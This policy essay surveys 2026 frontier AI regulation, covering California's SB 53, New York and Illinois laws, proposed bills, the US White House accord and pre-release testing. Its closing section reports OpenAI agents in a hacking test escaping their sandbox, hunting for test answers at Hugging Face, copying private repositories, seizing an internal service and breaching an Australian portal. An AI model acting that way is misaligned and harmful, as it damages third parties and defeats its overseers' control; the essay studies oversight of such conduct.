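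The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, its rules on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them, so the result is weak evidence of what will happen now.

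The researchers also had to infer the reasons for delays from public sources. A company that dislikes a law may blame it for a delay that had several causes. Conversely, companies may respond to regulation by quietly designing a product differently or never planning a European release, and the data would not count either as a delay.

John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. That is reasonable, since people in Europe lose out when a useful model reaches them late. But some delays are an intended benefit of the law, such as when a company postpones a release because its model failed a safety test. A count of late releases can't separate these delays from pointless ones.

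So far, Europeans' access to new models seems to have suffered only modestly. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, though developers could use it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or the UK. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be the bigger obstacle for Europeans, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models in 2026.

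## California's frontier AI law and those modelled on it

Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. SB 53 is a fairly pure case of enforced self-regulation. A large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the state can seek a fine if the developer breaks it or makes false statements about it.

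### What SB 53 requires

The law covers *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. The requirement to write a framework and the fines apply only to these companies. A start-up that spent $1 billion training a very capable model but had $300 million in annual revenue would be exempt from both.

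A framework must address *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people with bad medical advice would fall outside this definition.

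The law lists the topics a framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside testers, but lets the company decide how to address each one. The company has to review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

According to the law firm Steptoe, a developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outsiders took part. They can remove trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published. In the EU, by contrast, officials receive a detailed report on each model, and the public sees a summary only in some cases.

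Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. These summaries matter because a developer may use a model for months before selling it. The public does not receive them. The law, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, exempts them from public records requests and requires the office to limit which of its staff can read them.

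Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office has to review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. This is an odd choice, because the victim of a break-in may notice it before the developer does.

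The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. These employees may report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The rules do not cover disclosures to private evaluators, so an employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, would need some other legal protection.

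The law also lets developers follow a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting instead of California's own rules, provided the document is at least as strict and the Office of Emergency Services has approved it. Breaking the federal document then counts as breaking SB 53, so otherwise unenforceable guidance becomes binding on a developer that chooses to follow it. The office has to withdraw its approval if the document falls below California's requirements. This avoids a problem with the Texas law, whose legal defence automatically follows the latest federal text.

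### How the audit duty disappeared

SB 53 replaced a much tougher bill. SB 1047, which both chambers passed in 2024, would have required safety tests, yearly third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One objection was that the bill's threshold would become outdated, so it could cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached dangerous abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

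Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state would trust companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but would require them to disclose evidence that others could check.

SB 53 was meant to put this into practice, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it much narrower than SB 1047. Legislators narrowed it further by removing a proposed requirement that large developers hire outside auditors every year from 2030. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that they removed the attorney general's proposed power to update the law's definitions. The state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature, so the threshold could become outdated,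 as critics feared SB 1047's would.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. Hardly anyone was qualified to do audits in 2025. That was a respectable argument against them, but a poor reason to drop a duty that would not have started for more than four years, because a firm date would have encouraged people to train for the work. Without audits, SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose.

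### Can a company simply promise less?

A company can comply with SB 53 by promising very little and keeping that promise. Suppose one developer promises 20 days of outside testing before each release but allows only 15, while another promises only to "consider appropriate testing", considers it, and does none. The first has broken its framework and could be fined. The second probably has not, even though it took less care. This gives developers a reason to make their commitments vague.

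Supporters of the law reply that publishing frameworks exposes the weak ones. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) present its transparency rules as a way to generate evidence, and a Brookings article makes a similar case for disclosure rather than limits on what models can do. Anyone can compare a vague framework with a competitor's better one, as the Future of Life Institute does in its index. However, a bad grade does a company little harm unless customers, investors or legislators respond to it.

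The best test of the law so far came in September 2026, when the nonprofit Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it at least three times. In the framework it published that May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for the same four dangers as the EU's code of practice, including loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any risk tiers.

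OpenAI told Forlini it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, so their absence doesn't prove that it skipped the assessments. Even so, the law requires a published summary of the assessments made under the framework, and the missing loss-of-control category is hard to explain.

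The case partly supports the law's defenders. Within four months, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, found an apparent breach using only public documents. New York City's hiring law achieved less with audits that employers could choose not to post. But the Midas Project could do this because OpenAI had made a specific promise. If OpenAI had said only that it would take loss of control into account, the Midas Project would have had nothing to check.

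The promise may have been specific partly because of the EU's code. A company that has already defined measurable tiers for that code gains little by being vague under California's law. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has less reason to be precise.

### The first year

Two think tanks have assessed the law. In October, the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, called compulsory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) called SB 53 a critical first step in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They said California still had to build up model testing, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

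The two reports support transparency for different reasons, which have different implications for later rules. If the reason is that AI moves too fast for detailed rules, it will still apply next year. Ziosi and colleagues argue instead that acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed, so the state should first collect evidence and then use it to decide what to require. On their reasoning, evidence of serious enough harm would justify stronger rules.

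The events of 2026 favour the Carnegie position. As Ziosi and colleagues note, dangers that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. AEI's point about speed is still a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against outside oversight, because a rule about who may inspect a developer doesn't go out of date with each new model.

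The Carnegie writers know the subject very well, but some of them are judging their own idea and have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind "trust but verify", has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

The law's weakest part so far is incident reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wants to strengthen SB 53, thinks it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, met the threshold for a report. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) concludes that much of what the public knows about these incidents was disclosed voluntarily by companies. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on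 the incidents it has reviewed, but the figures will be anonymous and combined, and with so few developers they may reveal very little.

### A lawsuit under older laws

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53, but it has sued a developer under other laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-ins by its agents, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The heading of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

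Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct SB 53 was designed to punish. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The older laws may be more useful to him because they let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which could affect the company far more than a $1 million fine.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, it shows how little SB 53 adds to the state's monitoring capacity. Unlike the European Commission, California has no right under its law to inspect models, so the attorney general has to argue over documents.

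### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed laws that share nearly all of SB 53's definitions, requirements and enforcement methods, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The laws differ mostly in how much oversight of developers they require.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. This makes one office continuously responsible for these companies, whereas California divides the work between an emergency agency and the attorney general. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also raises the maximum fine from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one.

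Three violations could therefore cost a company up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $7 million is a little over an hour's revenue. Rising fines are a sensible idea that Ayres and Braithwaite would support in principle, but these start and finish too low to deter a rich company that expects to gain from a breach.

Illinois's law, SB 315, went further on verification by requiring large developers to have an independent third-party audit, which advocates had sought without success in both of the other states. This addresses the main gap in SB 53, because an auditor can look at evidence that the company would not publish. The requirement doesn't guarantee the quality of the audits, and Illinois could end up with false reports like Gujarat's unless somebody checks the auditors' work.

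The Illinois audit could also affect people in other states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, and an audit of a company's safety practices covers the same models that Californians use. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. This suits OpenAI in one respect, since complying with one set of mild rules costs less than complying with fifty different ones.

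The federal government has opposed state laws of this kind. KPMG (2026) warns that the government may challenge or override some of them, and that it is unclear how much the option of following federal rules instead would reduce this risk.

### AB 1 and evaluators chosen by the state

By September 2026, Newsom was reconsidering parts of the bill he had vetoed. After the break-ins by AI agents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told them to speed up two new laws on auditing, though neither requires AI developers to hire an auditor.

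The first, SB 813, lets the state approve private organisations that assess AI systems. It looks like a voluntary version of the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. A company that gets an assessment can cite it if it is later sued over harm, but Moses notes that the court doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. This is much weaker protection than a safe harbour, which is right while nobody knows how reliable the assessments will be. The second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards, starting in 2029.

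The state's recommendations followed on 18 November and appear in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Hadfield was among the four experts who advised on them. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap AI systems' work on building their own successors. The minimum standards would address the problem of weak frameworks, because a company could no longer choose all of its own rules.

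On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would turn several of these ideas into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower threshold for model size. The main changes are:

| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Strictest duties apply to developers with | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research |
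| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside oversight | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency orders | None | The state could suspend training, use or release |

Using research spending instead of revenue would close the gap that leaves out well-funded start-ups. The lower computing threshold would bring in more companies. Because it matches the EU's, it could also bring in many models that are no longer near the frontier. Bauer-Kahan limits this problem by reserving the strongest duties for the biggest spenders.

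*Embedded evaluators* would give large developers continuing independent oversight instead of occasional audits. Because the state would assign the evaluators, a company couldn't pick the most lenient one. The Gujarat experiment can't show how well assignment would work alone, because the researchers tested it only together with other changes. California would also have to find enough evaluators in a very small field.

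AB 1 would also make developers assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. Combined with the emergency orders, this is a much stronger precaution than anything in SB 53. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services would issue the orders. That office deals mostly with disasters, so it would need a lot of technical help to judge when a model is dangerous enough to stop.

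Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 and a companion bill, SB 27, which goes further. Under SB 27, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risk, and independent reviewers would verify the figures. The state could then limit the share used for frontier research. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but he expects good objections to SB 27 and wants technical problems in AB 1 fixed.

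Neither bill is law. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so AB 1 would normally start in 2028 if legislators approve it in 2027. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, thinks AI could begin fully automating its own improvement in 2027, so the bill might take effect too late to address the danger that worries him most. An urgency clause would bring the date forward but needs a two-thirds vote. SB 53 passed the state senate 37–0, although it was a milder bill.

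Congress could also stop AB 1. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft would require an independent third-party assessment, so developers could avoid California's evaluators but still need an outside assessment.

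## Washington's voluntary accord and pre-release testing

Congress has passed no law to regulate frontier AI developers. In 2026 the Trump administration instead asked them to let officials test their most capable models before release. In an accord signed on 29 September, six companies also promised to monitor their own models and have outsiders check that work. Both arrangements are formally voluntary, but the testing is less so in practice, because the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

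### Access before release

The testing arrangement began in early June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, Trump asked for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly says it does not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI was also pressing for federal rules at the time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company published its own blueprint the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders.

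The American framework's maximum of 30 days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice suggests giving testers, though a company could offer less. American officials could start sooner than European ones, who often receive a full report only after a model has gone on sale. On timing alone, the American framework is the better precaution.

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The meeting produced a new voluntary framework. The government kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

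Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the government's testers see, or even whether they get models with the safeguards switched off. Outsiders also don't know what officials do when they find a problem, or how a small developer would learn that its next model is capable enough to be covered.

The US government has a fair reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding the test procedure. China publishes its sample sizes and pass marks for chatbots, and the US government could do the same without releasing any questions.

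### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes both episodes.

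Export controls let the government require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. Congress designed them mainly to keep useful military technology away from foreign rivals, but they also suit AI models well. A model offered online can have foreign users from its first day, so a company barred from serving foreigners could struggle to serve anyone. The rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

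The government therefore had power over releases before Congress had given it such a power for AI safety. The European Commission needed a new statute and had to wait two years for a similar power.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can sell its product. No American rule requires AI developers to get permission. But if officials tested a new model and told its developer they were worried, a sensible company would wait until they were satisfied. It would know that the government can make it withdraw a model, and that a withdrawal after launch would hurt customers who had begun to rely on it. The Lawfare article concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

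The administration rejects that description, and can point to its general approach as well as the disclaimer in the June order. The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On the day of the September accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

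Lawfare's description fits the largest developers fairly well, though the evidence is only one forced withdrawal and one request. The arrangement also lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable. A nuclear operator can read its licence requirements and challenge the regulator's decision. An AI developer has no published standard to meet, so it can't be sure what would get a model approved or withdrawn.

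Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "bogeyman" for Trump's political movement. This doesn't show that politics influenced the June decision, but if the government published its criteria, people could check whether it had treated Anthropic like other companies.

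The government lacks the intermediate penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It can ask a company to cooperate or take its product off the market, but it cannot impose a modest fine on one that gives testers too little time. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a regulator in this position to use its drastic power rarely. If so, developers might comply on the most serious matters and be lax about the rest.

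### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that it began with a conversation at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at the dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

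Trump signed the accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House pledges and the EU's code of practice, so they don't object to voluntary commitments in general. Meta refused to sign the EU's code and then drafted this much shorter text. Meta's conduct fits Shaffer and Pollack's observation that parties who dislike one set of rules may promote another, although most of the other signatories accepted both texts.

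The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four commitments, under which each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems;
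2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that independently assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

It is an advantage that the controls apply during training as well as after release, because several of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, before any customer was involved. The accord also gives the board a source of information besides the executives who want to launch the product.

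However, the four layers are not independent checks, because the team, the auditor and the committee all depend heavily on what the internal controls record. As in the earlier worked example, extra reviewers can't find events that nobody recorded. To find them, an auditor would have to run its own tests, which the accord doesn't clearly require.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. This could eventually lead to something like INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, but the accord's signatories have not agreed to let their peers inspect and grade them, as INPO's members do.

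### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. They agreed on dates for each commitment, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to do | Date |
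|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable for them | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside assessment | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Deadlines make it much easier to see whether a company has kept its word. Each company now has until New Year's Day to hire an auditor, whereas the September text gave no clear deadline.

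The order of the dates is awkward, though, because companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors are supposed to check. The board committees aim to meet by the day those standards are due, so they may have no audit to discuss. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording on the committees is also softer than the rest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies only "will aim" to have them meet.

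Twenty-eight days is also a short time to hire an auditor, because few people do this work and six companies now need them at once. OpenAI has a head start with the four outside organisations in its assessment pilot. Other companies may turn to general auditing firms, which have more staff but less experience with AI models.

### What the accord leaves undefined

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the outside assessment. She points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes them independent, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments.

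Suppose one developer gives an experienced evaluator three months, access to its logs and a version of the model without safeguards. Another hires the consultants who designed its controls and asks them to check only whether one alarm switches on. Both have "partnered" with an outside assessor. Desai warns that customers could mistake a narrow report like the second developer's for a general endorsement.

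Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited assessments of AI systems, as the article discloses. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality, with accreditation where appropriate. Her company would probably gain from those rules, and small evaluators without accreditation might lose work, but her description of the gap is correct. She also accepts that assurance professionals and technical evaluators have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. She says less about who should choose and pay the auditor, which the experiment in Gujarat changed with striking results.

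Another gap is that the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and a company may set a low target for its controls. If it designs an alarm to catch half of all attempted break-ins by its models, and the alarm catches half, the auditor can truthfully report success. The audit will be useful only if the minimum standards due in January, which will differ by company, are demanding.

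The accord names only the board committee as a reader of the reports and includes no commitment to share them with the government or the public. Directors need this information, and an auditor may write more frankly for a small audience. But a company could announce that it had passed an audit without letting outsiders see what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues propose a public summary that the auditor confirms is fair, which would reduce this problem with little downside.

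The accord also sets no consequence for a company that ignores a finding or misses a date. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The task force now does some of this oversight. It can call a meeting and ask difficult questions, but the accord does not let it impose a penalty.

### The dispute over self-policing

Defenders of the accord can fairly point to its speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed document in about a week, while the EU needed nine months to draft its code. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Johnson told reporters that technology had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus in Congress was "elusive". But the accord was quick partly because it left out the hard questions. It is a page long and doesn't define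 an auditor, as the EU code does.

Their argument about technical knowledge is stronger. Trump said that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Companies know their systems best, and they sometimes share what they learn without a legal order. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement that they had told the government first and were withholding the methods. A hostile relationship might have made such cooperation harder, though no company would gain much from hiding a danger like that.

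Companies also hold models back voluntarily. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress and sometimes not training a model at all. But Basu notes that, on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents first broke into other organisations' computers. If that is right, an internal team like the one in the accord helps only when somebody, perhaps the board committee, can make the executives listen.

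Trump expects commercial pressure to discipline the companies. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're really going to be policing each other." He reasoned that the companies themselves are at stake if something goes wrong. The chemical industry had the same incentive after Bhopal, but its members still improved no faster than other companies. The AI companies also have no means of inspecting each other, so one developer would seldom know that another was cutting corners.

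Critics want enforceable rules. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much and warned that hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues add that companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, so part of the accord may change nothing.

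Supporters of the accord disagree about where it leads. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The accord's text says it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time. Voluntary rules work better when companies believe binding ones could follow, and Trump weakened that threat by promising on the same day not to restrict the industry.

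The June withdrawal suggests that some threat remains. A company that has watched officials remove two of a rival's models will be reluctant to antagonize the White House. But the government has not connected that power to the accord, so a developer that misses the December deadline cannot know whether it will face a phone call, a forced withdrawal or no consequence.

### Whether a public promise has legal force

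Someone other than the White House might still hold a company to its promise, because American law has long punished misleading statements to customers and investors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC has often applied this rule to companies that broke their own privacy policies. A first offence often leads only to an order about future conduct. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises to its users. Seven years later, in 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

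A missed deadline would make a weak case, since few customers choose a chatbot because its maker promised to hire an auditor by a certain date. The case would be stronger if a company falsely advertised to hospitals that independent auditors had confirmed its safeguards, when the auditors had examined only one out of ten. The hospitals could reasonably say that the company had misled them.

The FTC may not want to bring such a case. Duball notes that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the FTC. State attorneys general can act without Trump. California is already suing OpenAI, partly for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards, and that case may show how seriously courts take such promises.

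Investors have a separate remedy. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have public shareholders, and Anthropic has had them since November. If one of these companies knowingly made a false statement about its safety controls and its shares fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue. If the false statement was in the documents for a public offering, they generally wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

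One limit on this is that courts tend to dismiss securities claims based on vague assurances. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court found a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to legal compliance too generic for investors to rely on. A promise of "robust" controls therefore probably creates little liability, whereas a specific claim such as "we have hired an auditor" can be proved false. As under California's SB 53, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

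Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors about risks, which makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus mentions possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the chance of large and unpredictable legal claims. But a company may not present a problem as only possible when it has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Google's parent, which had allegedly concealed a security flaw in its social network while describing the risks in general terms.

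People harmed by a model may be able to sue without relying on a voluntary commitment. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking a state law on computer access through its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

These laws could make an AI company liable for a false statement, which the accord does not do. They offer little precaution, since a case usually begins after somebody has lost money or suffered harm. They also can't hold Microsoft or Amazon to promises those companies never made.

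### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed turning parts of these arrangements into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of the proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft Great American AI Act. They differ in what else they would make binding:

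| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The Commerce Department already showed in June that it could take a model off the market. A law would give it a publicly stated reason and dedicated AI safety staff. That would help developers as well as the public, since a company could then argue that its model did not meet the legal test for a dangerous one.

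Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three proposals and the closest to the existing arrangement, though it would add a legal basis. It would set no binding standards, so companies would keep much of their freedom to decide what counts as safe, and the regulator would step in when it judged a model dangerous.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would change what happens when the regulator does nothing. Suppose companies finish 20 advanced models in a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine 10. The other 10 can go on sale unexamined if the regulator only has the power to block models, but they have to wait if every model needs approval. Requiring approval is safer, but an understaffed office could delay useful products for months, and companies would have good reason to complain. The EU's AI Office already has too few people to examine every model thoroughly, even without an approval requirement.

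The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in how companies operate. Its government evaluators would work inside developers without depending on them for future contracts, a dependence that Desai's rules would only reduce. The liability clause covers harm that a model does to third parties even if its developer didn't intend it, so a company could not avoid liability by saying that it never told its agent to break in. Most of the bans in the Texas law, by contrast, depend on intent. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow would be the hardest to use, because officials would first need a reliable way to measure them.

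The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. He opposes federal AI legislation, and the draft had only one Republican backer in early December. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

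## Who noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. Two of the break-ins are documented well enough to trace who noticed and when. One was at Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, and the other was at a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face caught the intruders within days, but the Australian government didn't know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI sent an email almost three months later.

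### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. The test environment should have had no open internet access, but the agents got out and looked for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. A prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

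Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that the company published with it on 26 August:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
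| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
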